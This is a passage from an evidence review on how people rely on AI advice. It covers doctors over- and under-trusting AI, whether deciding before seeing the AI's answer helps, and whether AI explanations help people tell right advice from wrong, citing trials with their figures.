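| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Drug's rated effectiveness for "lowly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
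| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, doctors withheld an effective drug from almost half of the patients labelled "lowly sensitive". In the second, they believed that a useless drug worked, and that it worked better for the patients the AI had picked out.

Following the labels also made the mistake harder to discover. A doctor who treats 89% of her 30 "highly sensitive" patients leaves only about three untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug. She could still have discovered the mistake by comparing treated patients with different labels, since about 70% of them recovered whichever label they had.

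The disease was fictitious, so these doctors had no medical knowledge to check the labels against. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to a system may be reasonable without such knowledge, but argue that the doctors' final ratings should still have reflected the 60 outcomes they had just seen. Even without AI, people can come to believe that a useless drug works, especially when most patients recover anyway, so the labels account only for the gap of about 20 points between the two groups of patients. Neither experiment included labels from a human source, so it is unclear whether the mention of AI made any difference.

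### Rejecting advice that would have helped

The best-known evidence of underreliance comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use OpenAI's language model GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources, and the rest had only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%.

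The trial didn't count how often physicians saw a right answer from GPT-4 and rejected it, though some may have done so. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the physicians wrote their own, so the physicians may never have seen answers as good as the ones that scored 92%. The scoring also gave credit for listing findings for and against several diagnoses, which a language model can do faster than a doctor with ten minutes per case.

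In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) asked 372 Danish family doctors to estimate how likely it was that patients described on paper had a urinary tract infection. The doctors then saw a test result and revised their estimates. Some were told the result came from a dipstick, the test strip that doctors routinely use on urine, and others that it came from an AI. The two were equally accurate, and the doctors knew how accurate they were. Even so, doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick, and about a third largely ignored the AI.

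Doctors who used the AI tended to work in clinics that used more technology in general, but their prescribing and quality of care were similar to those of doctors who ignored it. Those who ignored it were more likely to express scepticism or to object that they couldn't see how it worked. A general dislike of uncertain evidence can't explain the difference, because the dipstick results were just as fallible as the AI.

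Later trials of language models have mostly found larger gains than Goh's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians scored 75% on average with their usual resources, and 82% or 85% with a system that compared its own assessment with theirs. The AI alone scored 90%. In an earlier trial by Qazi's group, 58 Pakistani physicians, all trained to use language models, scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where the lead researchers work. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students named the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases with ChatGPT-4o and 32.4% without it. The students with the model also did better than the model alone, so their own judgement must have contributed.

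Gains were largest where people scored lowest without help. The AI has more mistakes to correct when people are wrong more often, so these trials don't necessarily show that people have become better at using advice. The models and the training also differed from those in Goh's trial. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, however, a language model's standard output raised physicians' accuracy by 5 points, which was not statistically significant.

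There is much less evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes on patients who had used the chatbot with notes on patients who had not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would be just as similar if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, so the result is weak evidence of whether they used it well.

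### Why people give way, and why they resist

*Anchoring* is one possible explanation. In the pathology experiment, the experts' final estimates were roughly a weighted average of their own earlier estimate (0.55) and the AI's (0.44). Rosbach and colleagues interpret the AI's influence as anchoring, but averaging two independent estimates is often sensible, so the weight alone doesn't prove bias. The stronger evidence is that the AI still influenced the experts' estimates, though less, when its own estimate was poor. People can also anchor on their own first idea, which is a proposed but untested explanation for the small gain in Goh's trial.

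A person is also more likely to accept advice that is hard to check. The review *Augmentation or erosion* hypothesizes that this is why AI has helped more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis. In one colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, software that marked suspicious spots raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. A doctor can check a mark by looking at the spot, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one.

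When an AI misses something, the doctor has no mark to check and must search the whole image to find the mistake. The same review describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they had the AI. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so such misses are likely to be far rarer in actual screening. Easy checking isn't always enough, since the doctors in Vinas's study saw every patient's outcome on the screen and still believed the labels.

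Time pressure had a mixed effect on the pathology experts. They judged half of the images with a ten-second countdown, which raised the weight they gave the AI's estimate from 0.41 to 0.48. They abandoned right answers equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 out of 280 cases each. The resulting errors were larger under pressure, averaging 27.8 points against 19.4, but 19 cases are too few to be sure of the difference. Earlier studies had mixed results on whether people in a hurry rely on automation more or less. In a hospital, the pressure usually comes from a long list of patients, which a countdown may not imitate well.

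Experts who were less confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI only slightly more. Each one-point drop in confidence, on a five-point scale, was associated with a 0.03 increase in reliance, measured from 0 to 1. After seeing the AI's answer, however, experts who had moved closer to it were more confident. Average confidence also rose from 3.30 to 3.64 with the AI. A doctor who feels sure of a diagnosis may therefore be getting that confidence from the AI, in which case it is a poor guide to whether she needs to check.

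Fluent wording could make wrong advice more convincing. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment with nearly 800 people, from members of the public to family doctors. They used an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its reasoning in plain language. Plausible explanations swayed people even when the diagnosis was wrong, though those with clinical training were swayed much less. Fluency can't be the only reason people follow wrong advice, because Dratsch's radiologists saw only a category and Vinas's doctors saw only a two-word label.

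Pearson's participants followed guidance about equally often whether they thought it came from an AI or from people. *Augmentation or erosion* reports a similar result for physicians, whose accuracy fell about as much after wrong advice attributed to a human expert as after the same advice attributed to an AI. Some of what researchers call *automation bias* may therefore be a general difficulty in judging advice, whatever its source.

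Attitudes to AI have been a less consistent predictor. Among Pearson's participants who received AI guidance, those who felt less negative about AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. In Vinas's first experiment, doctors' attitudes to AI and their views of the system's reliability had no detectable effect on how they treated patients.

### What expertise protects against

Dratsch's mammogram results showed that experience reduces the harm from wrong advice but doesn't remove it. The more experienced pathology experts also moved less towards the AI's estimates. That measure doesn't separate good advice from bad, so some of them may have followed less of the AI's good advice as well as less of its bad advice.

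Experts are protected mainly by having their own answer to compare with the AI's, but this protection fails when a case lies outside what they know. When the doctors in Vinas's experiment faced an invented disease, they showed the same pattern as members of the public had in an earlier version. Knowing medicine is also different from knowing how to judge an AI system, and the Danish doctors often said they didn't understand how the tool turned patient data into a prediction.

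Good advice may reduce the gap in performance between experts and less experienced doctors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians at four levels of experience diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease. Working alone, the blood specialists did better than doctors who had recently finished their residency. After everyone had seen a language model's suggested diagnoses, the researchers found no significant differences between the levels, but with seven doctors at each level, the experiment was too small to show that they performed equally well. The less experienced doctors benefited from the model's suggestions, but they would have had less knowledge of their own to rely on if those suggestions had been wrong.

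### Both errors in one person

The same person can rely on an AI too little in one case and too much in the next. The Danish experiment shows how this can happen even when the AI's accuracy stays the same.

In that experiment, a negative test result was more informative than a positive one. One part of the standard dipstick detects about 81% of infections and correctly clears about 58% of patients without one. If a doctor thinks her patient has a 50% chance of infection, a positive result should therefore raise her estimate to 66%, and a negative one should lower it to 25%. Doctors allowed for this difference when they thought the result came from a dipstick. When it came from the AI, the doctors who used it gave positive and negative results about the same weight. As a result, they responded roughly as they should to a positive result but too little to a negative one.

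A doctor who moves 16 points in either direction would stop at 34% after a negative result from the AI. She might then prescribe an antibiotic to someone who probably doesn't need it. Huang and colleagues found that doctors prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after an equally informative negative dipstick result.

They also showed doctors a dipstick result together with an AI prediction, and explained that the prediction already took the dipstick into account. The doctors still changed their estimates almost as much as if the two results had been independent. Suppose the AI's positive prediction, with the dipstick included, should bring our doctor's estimate to 66%. If she counts a positive dipstick of the same strength again, her estimate rises to 79%, and she is more likely to treat a patient who has no infection. Telling her to trust the AI more would help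 the patient with the negative result, but it could make her even more certain that the uninfected patient has an infection.

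## Does it help to decide first and see the AI's answer later?

One of the cheapest ways to change an advice protocol is to change when the AI's answer appears. Researchers have tried five main versions:

- With *concurrent* advice, the AI's answer is on the screen from the start, and the person makes one decision.
- With *sequential* advice, the person records an answer, sees the AI's, and then keeps or changes their own.
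- With a *forced wait*, the AI's answer appears after a delay, but the person doesn't have to commit to anything in the meantime.
- With advice *on request*, the person sees the case alone and can press a button for the AI's answer or decide without it.
- With *withheld* advice, the system chooses when to show the AI's answer, for example only when it differs from the person's.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer is meant to prevent anchoring and make people think harder about the case. But it takes time and annoys people, and someone who has committed to an answer may defend it against good advice.

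Designers call a deliberate obstacle like this *friction*. They usually try to remove it from software, but here they add it in the hope that slowing people down will improve their decisions.

### The experiment on meals

The idea came to AI research from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make doctors pause before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people rarely weigh each AI suggestion on its merits and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation can improve. In their 2021 experiment on replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, the simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. The table shows how often participants picked the right one.

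| | No AI | AI shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

With cognitive forcing, participants overrelied on the AI on 48% of the meals where it was wrong, down from 64%. But they still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI, and their accuracy over all meals hardly changed. Their 19-point gain on the meals where the AI was wrong, a quarter of the total, should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points. Since it didn't, they must have done roughly five points worse on the meals where the AI was right. They seem to have overrelied on the AI less but also rejected more of its correct advice.

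The cognitive forcing column combines the sequential, forced-wait and on-request versions. These three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer any of them.

Users rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64. They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted their version more did worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its protocol by customer satisfaction might therefore pick one that leads to worse decisions when the AI is wrong.

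Buçinca and colleagues also used a short questionnaire to test whether the benefit depended on how much people enjoy effortful thinking. The full task was to find both the right ingredient and its best replacement, and almost everyone failed it when the AI's advice was wrong. In those cases, cognitive forcing raised accuracy from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking and from 3% to 6% among the others, though the smaller rise could be chance. Both groups gained about 20 percentage points on finding the ingredient alone, so the benefit was unequal only on the harder measure.

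### Stronger results with misleading advice

A more recent experiment found a benefit with less sign of a drawback. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly divided 240 trainee teachers in China into three groups. One group answered before seeing an AI's recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and the third worked without AI. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation attributed the silence to a lack of engagement and suggested calling on students at random.

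Six of the 12 recommendations matched the answers of an expert panel, and six contained a planted mistake. When the advice was misleading, trainees who answered first got both the plan and the reason right in 53.5% of cases, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. The trainees who answered first did about as well as trainees without AI. When the advice was good, those who answered first scored 65.2% and those who saw the advice first scored 66.2%. That difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out that answering first lowers scores by about ten points when the advice is good.

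The groups differed in more than the order of events. Trainees who saw the advice before answering received a prompt to reread the scenario after their first answer, which should, if anything, have helped them catch mistakes. Those who answered before seeing the advice had to produce their own plan and a reason for it, and then had two answers to compare. Yan did not measure which of these steps caused the difference in results.

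Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found a similar pattern when laypeople judged criminal defendants. In the first of their two experiments, 150 people in Spain read witness statements from three cases. A fictitious AI assessed the defendant's guilt correctly in the first two cases and incorrectly in the third. Across both experiments, incorrect assessments harmed people's judgements most when people saw them before judging the case themselves.

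Agudo and colleagues also describe a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people estimated the chance that defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. The most accurate participants were those who made their own estimate, saw the algorithm's and then revised theirs. Sequential advice may suit this task well because people can choose a number between the two estimates, whereas a trainee teacher has to pick one plan.

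### Doctors and a failing AI

If deciding first protects people from bad advice, it should help most when an AI malfunctions. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 participants to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They call the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half classified the recording and rated their confidence before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own.

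The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. In the experiment it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, then five, and finally none.

Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. On the last ten, participants who judged first scored 52%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. The AI was wrong on all ten and there were only two options, so every error matched the AI's answer. Participants who judged first therefore ended up agreeing with the AI 48% of the time, compared with 35% for the others.

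Few participants realised that the AI had become less reliable. Six of the 48 mentioned it afterwards without prompting. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

The results don't establish that judging first made people worse. Over all 40 recordings, the two groups did about equally well, and the statistical test showed only that the gap between them varied from block to block (p = 0.037). Scores were so spread out that the 95% interval for the gap on the last ten recordings runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The apparent harm on those recordings could therefore be chance, but any benefit is likely to be small.

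Tiredness or harder recordings could also explain the overall decline. But in the group that judged first, the answers people gave before seeing the AI's did not become significantly less accurate, so they could still do the task. For the last ten recordings, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning. The steady first answers suggest that the mismatch did not make the sounds much harder to classify, but it may still have changed how people responded to the AI. Schlicker and colleagues can't separate the mismatch's effect from that of the AI's errors.

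The researchers tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Participants' confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though those answers did not become less accurate. Doubting themselves first was reasonable given what the researchers had told them about the AI's accuracy. A doctor who is right on 75% of recordings and believes the AI is right on 96% should expect the AI to be right in 89% of their disagreements, if their errors are independent. So even if she judges first, she has good reason to switch to the AI's answer when they disagree.

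Real failures are usually less simple than the one in this experiment, where the AI's reliability only declined, and did so within 40 recordings. Participants also had little other information, while a doctor in a clinic could examine the patient.

The first answers could still have been useful to a hospital that logged them. If our 75% accurate doctor works with an AI that is right 90% of the time, her first answer will differ from the AI's on about 30% of recordings. If the AI starts getting every recording wrong, their answers will differ on 75%. The hospital could notice such a jump even if none of its doctors did. Schlicker and colleagues likewise think that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect a malfunction.

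### Four protocols in four medical settings

Cabitza and colleagues compared a wider range of protocols, using data from doctors who read knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, endoscopy videos and ECGs, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Their names for the protocols are unusual:

- *Traditional*: the doctor sees the case and the AI's answer together, then decides.
- *Inhibition*: the doctor decides, sees the AI's answer, then confirms or changes the decision.
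- *Displacement*: a doctor decides and never sees the AI's answer. If the AI agrees, the decision stands. If it disagrees, a second doctor judges the case independently and the majority wins.
- *Replacement*: the AI decides alone.

| Accuracy | MRI | X-ray | Endoscopy | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 84% | not tested | not tested | 82% |
| Inhibition | 77% | 88% | 80% | 66% |
| Displacement (simulated) | 87% | 89% | 85% | 63% |
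| Replacement | 80% | 78% | 82% | 70% |
| Doctors alone | 76% | 79% | 77% | 54% |

Doctors worked with the AI only under the traditional and inhibition protocols, and only the MRI and ECG studies tested both. In the MRI study, 14 radiologists read 240 scans, half under each protocol. In the ECG study, the researchers randomly assigned 44 medical professionals to one of the two. Showing the AI's answer at once did better than showing it later, by 7 points in the MRI study and 16 in the ECG study.

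The radiologists who decided first finished only one point above their unaided accuracy, although the AI was right more often than they were. They may have held on to their first answers too firmly. The ECG result is harder to believe. If participants are right 54% of the time, the AI is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the participant, the AI or both will be right in about 86% of cases. To score 82%, participants would then have to tell good advice from bad almost perfectly. The group that saw the AI's answer immediately may have contained better ECG readers, but we can't tell, because that group never gave answers without the AI.

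A computer simulated the displacement protocol using doctors' recorded first answers, so no doctor actually worked under it. For each case, the computer drew one doctor's answer at random and compared it with the AI's. If they differed, it drew another doctor's answer to the same case. Because there were only two options, the second doctor's answer always decided the outcome.

Displacement is a majority vote between two doctors and an AI, so its accuracy is easy to work out if their errors are independent:

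displacement accuracy = H × A + (1 − H) × A × H + H × (1 − A) × H

Here H is the doctors' accuracy and A is the AI's. The first term covers cases where the first doctor and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the AI is right and the second doctor agrees with it, and the third covers cases where only the first doctor is right and the second doctor agrees with the first. For the MRI scans, H is 0.76 and A is 0.80, so the terms are about 0.61, 0.15 and 0.12. The unrounded terms add up to 87%, the same figure the simulation gave.

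Displacement doesn't depend on doctors judging the AI's advice well, because they never see it. Part of the gain comes from the second doctor, whom the other protocols don't have. The radiologists' first answers differed from the AI's on 32% of the scans, so a hospital would need about 132 readings for every 100 scans. A fairer test would also give the traditional protocol a second reader for doubtful cases. The vote also depends on the participants being competent at the task. On the ECGs, where participants alone were right barely half the time, displacement did worse than the AI.

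Cabitza and colleagues report that displacement was significantly better than every other protocol for MRI and endoscopy. However, their margin of error for displacement shrinks as the computer makes more random draws, even if the number of doctors stays the same, so it gives little indication of whether 14 different radiologists would produce the same result. The conclusion they emphasise, that no protocol was best everywhere, is sound.

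### When the two orders come out about equal

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) used an AI with a more realistic error rate. People judged whether two photographs showed the same man, helped by a working face-recognition system that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In one of the three experiments, 86 people each tried three procedures: answering without the AI, seeing its answer at once, and answering first, then seeing the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs.

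Accuracy was about 92.3% with the AI shown at once and 93.2% with the AI shown only after disagreement, which was not a significant difference. Both were better than working without AI. But the errors were of different kinds:

| Share of all decisions | AI shown at once | AI shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Followed wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
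| Made the AI's mistake unaided, so saw no advice | not applicable | 1.9% |

When a person and the AI made the same mistake, the system gave no advice, so nothing prompted the person to look again. With those cases counted, people ended up agreeing with a wrong AI more often than when they saw its answer at once. Kokje and colleagues note that the result reverses if they leave those cases out. Leaving them out favours withheld advice, though, because people who saw the AI's answer at once must also have faced pairs on which they would have made the same mistake alone.

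In another of the experiments, 80 people could ask for the AI's answer and did so on 26.5% of the pairs. They were about as accurate overall as when they always saw it. By not asking, they avoided some wrong advice but also missed some right advice. When they asked, they were more likely to follow the answer. People tend to ask when they are unsure, which is when they are least able to spot a mistake.

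Advice on request also helps only if people ask for it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people asked for AI advice less often when money was at stake. If professionals behave the same way, they may ask for advice less often when a decision is more important.

A system can also offer advice only when it is likely to improve the person's decision. Noti and Chen (2022) built such an algorithm in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with it than with advice that followed a fixed rule. Unlike a simple delay, this approach requires information about how the person decides.

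*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, provides the most direct comparison for medical diagnosis. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 points in favour of the AI going second to 8 points in favour of it going first. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

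Clinicians who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test closest to treating a patient. The interval was wide, from 1 to 16 points, and this was one of several comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated. Clinicians who answered first also benefited from the AI. After they saw its output, their scores on those parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

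In this trial, the order affected the AI as well as the clinicians. Clinicians who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the language model tended to repeat them despite instructions to disregard them. In the 58 cases the researchers examined, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, and 3% when the AI had. Such copying makes the AI less useful as a second opinion, and hospitals could avoid it by having the AI produce its answer before it receives the clinician's.

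### Do people cling to their first answer?

In the face-matching task, committing to an answer first did not make people less open to correction, though the comparison is rough. When people had answered wrongly and the AI then showed them the right answer, they kept their own about 41% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer at once rejected correct advice even more often, as the table shows.

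In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear and then saw an AI's recommendation. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's answer in 79% of those cases, and were right in 96% of the cases where they accepted it. They rejected it in the other 104 cases and were right in only 32% of them. Those rejections accounted for at most 71 wrong diagnoses, while 384 initial errors were corrected after the clinicians saw the AI's output. No group saw the AI's answer from the start, so the study can't show whether answering first made clinicians less willing to accept it.

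In the same study, clinicians abandoned 46 correct diagnoses after seeing the AI's output. The AI had agreed with the original diagnosis in 33 of those cases, so researchers shouldn't attribute every change of mind to bad advice.

### When the order matters

Whether deciding first helps depends largely on how often the AI is wrong. In Yan's experiment, answering first gained 16.2 points when the advice was misleading and lost 1.0 point when it was good. If half the advice is bad, the average gain is 7.6 points. If trainees behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong 10% of the time, the gain would shrink to 0.7 points, and below an error rate of about 6% answering first would make results worse. If the true loss on good advice were four points, which is well within the data's uncertainty, the AI would have to be wrong about 20% of the time before answering first helped. This may be why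 deciding first does better in experiments with many planted errors but made little difference with Kokje's more accurate AI.

Deciding first shows people when they disagree with the AI, but they also need evidence to work out who is right. Yan's trainees could reread a scenario that contained the evidence against the bad advice. Participants in the heart-sound trial could only replay the same recording, and the only other information they had about the AI was a reassuring accuracy figure.

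Supporters of friction also argue that doctors who keep making their own diagnoses may keep their skills. Cabitza's and Schlicker's groups both raise this possibility, but neither tested it. If it is true, deciding first might be worthwhile even where it does not improve accuracy today.

In Everett's trial, answering before seeing the AI's answer took clinicians 57 seconds longer per case on average, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers left out six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. At that rate, a doctor with 30 such cases a day would spend an extra 46 minutes. To limit the extra time, a clinic could ask for a first answer only while a new AI is on trial, or on a random sample of cases afterwards, which would still reveal a sudden rise in disagreements. It could also ask for one only when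 a doctor's measured trust in the AI seems too high.

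## Do explanations help people tell right advice from wrong?

When a doctor and an AI disagree, an explanation is meant to help the doctor find out which of them is right. If an AI suggests pneumonia because of a shadow in the lower left lung, for example, the doctor can look at that spot. She has more reason to accept the advice if she finds the shadow, and she can reject it if she finds a fold in the patient's gown instead.

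Some systems explain an answer by listing the facts that counted most towards it, and others highlight the parts of an image that influenced it. Language models write their reasons in prose. A model generates these reasons the same way it generates its answer, by predicting likely text. They therefore aren't a record of how it reached the answer, but a reader can still check them against the case.

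In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues cited five early studies suggesting that when an AI was wrong, people who saw its explanations still made worse decisions than they would have without the AI.

### When an explanation only persuades

Deniz, the invented X-ray reader, accepts 80% of the AI's good advice (his RAIR) and resists 50% of its bad advice (his RSR). If the AI starts to give reasons that sound equally good whether its answer is right or wrong, and they make him 10 percentage points more likely to switch to its answer in both cases, his RAIR rises to 90% but his RSR falls to 40%.

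| | RAIR | RSR | Score if the AI is the better reader | Score if Deniz is the better reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.8 | 0.5 | 81 | 78 |
| Explanation that persuades equally | 0.9 | 0.4 | 82 | 77 |
| Explanation that helps him check | 0.9 | 0.6 | 84 | 81 |

The persuasive explanation raises his score by one point with the better AI and lowers it by one point with the worse AI. RAIR and RSR still add up to 1.3, so he hasn't become any better at telling good advice from bad. A researcher who tested only the better AI would see his score rise and might wrongly conclude that he had become better at this.

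Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found a result close to the middle row. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone in US census data had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw a written explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

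People who read neutral explanations followed the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction, but the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. Explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. The researchers found this in an analysis they hadn't planned, and they could have missed a small gain in accuracy. If people follow a 70% accurate AI five points more often on right and wrong predictions alike, their accuracy rises by only two points.

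The extremely persuasive explanations raised reliance less than the neutral ones did, perhaps because the exaggeration put people off. Participants also took much longer to answer after reading the extremely persuasive ones.

Some experiments had better results. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations made people somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong. Marusich and colleagues also cite an experiment at an art festival in which explanations improved people's decisions about picking mushrooms. Marusich and colleagues suggest that the benefit may depend on the task.

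### The MIT Solve experiment

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested written explanations of AI recommendations using submissions to MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. They randomly picked 48 of the 531 submissions to its 2024 health equity competition and asked 228 people to decide which should go on to the next round. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no recommendation, a pass-or-reject recommendation from GPT-4 alone, or the same recommendation with a written rationale.

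GPT-4 applied MIT Solve's five criteria. Three were largely factual, such as whether the venture had reached the prototype stage. The other two required judging whether the application was complete and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

| | No recommendation | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI overall | 54% | 73% | 75% |
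| Agreed when the AI recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreed when it recommended rejection on factual grounds | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Agreed when it recommended rejection on matters of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| Submissions passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |

The first column shows how often people reached the AI's answer without seeing it. Seeing the recommendation alone raised agreement by 19 points, and adding the rationale raised it by only two more. But the rationale raised agreement by about 12 points on rejections that rested on judgement, where screeners have the least to check the AI's reasons against.

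Lane and colleagues measured decision quality using ratings from outside judges. Screeners who received recommendations without rationales selected higher-rated submissions than those who received both or those who received neither.

It is uncertain whether recommendations with rationales are better than no AI, because other accounts of the experiment differ on this. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), covers 3,002 decisions and reports that both groups with AI did better than the group without it. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version in which only bare recommendations improved decisions. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, that version compared screeners with a panel of four experts and found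 that rationales made screeners reject more submissions the panel would have passed. In all the versions, rationales failed to improve on the bare recommendation.

Nobody knows which of the 48 ventures would have succeeded, so the experts' verdict is only a better-informed opinion. The AI's strictness was also partly the researchers' choice, because they set its pass mark to reject more than half of the submissions, as MIT Solve wanted. It passed 42%, while screeners working alone passed 68%. Recommendations without rationales may therefore have helped by making lenient screeners somewhat stricter, and the rationales may have made them too strict. With a lenient AI, the rationales might have led to a different kind of mistake.

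Of the 228 screeners, 156 were students or recent graduates and 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates, though press accounts describe the screeners as experienced. The AI's overall effect on whether screeners passed or rejected submissions was similar in the two groups.

Screeners may have read the rationale at the expense of the submission. Rationales ran to about 200 words, and a timer counted down two and a half minutes for each submission. Decision times were the same in all three conditions, so time spent on the rationale left less time for everything else. When the AI gave a rationale for rejecting a submission on factual grounds, screeners who clicked around the page more were more likely to overrule it. They may have found evidence against the AI this way, or clicked more because they already disagreed.

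*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) gives more direct evidence from eye tracking. Participants judged an AI's advice on hospital shift plans. When the advice came with an explanation, they looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. They welcomed the explanations, but they accepted no more of the advice and were no more confident in their decisions.

### Coloured patches on medical images

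Explanations for medical images often colour the areas that influenced the AI most. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether such explanations help clinicians when the AI is systematically wrong. They gave 457 clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute breathing failure and asked for the cause. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with no AI. With image explanations added, the drop was 9.1 points, and the difference between the two could be due to chance.

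An explanation should expose a consistent bias, but a coloured patch shows only which part of the image the AI relied on. The clinician still has to guess how the AI interpreted that part, and the patch can cover the right part of the lung even when the diagnosis is wrong.

Showing doctors which areas of a scan influenced the AI doesn't seem to add much when the AI is good, either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw those areas. The last gain was not statistically significant, but the surgeons had fewer mistakes left to correct by then, so a small benefit would have been hard to detect.

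### Written reasoning for radiologists

A written explanation can give a doctor more to check than a coloured patch. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared three ways for GPT-4 to present a diagnosis. The first gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second listed the five most likely diagnoses in order, with a short justification for each. The third gave step-by-step reasoning leading to a single diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to one of these formats or to work without the model, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases.

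Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of radiologists without AI, 9.7 points higher than with the list, and 7.2 points higher (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2) than with the diagnosis alone.

| | Diagnosis alone | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the AI got right | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 (first on the list) | 16 of 20 |
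| Radiologists gave the AI's answer when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges appear because the researchers also separated explanations that were correct from explanations that contained errors.

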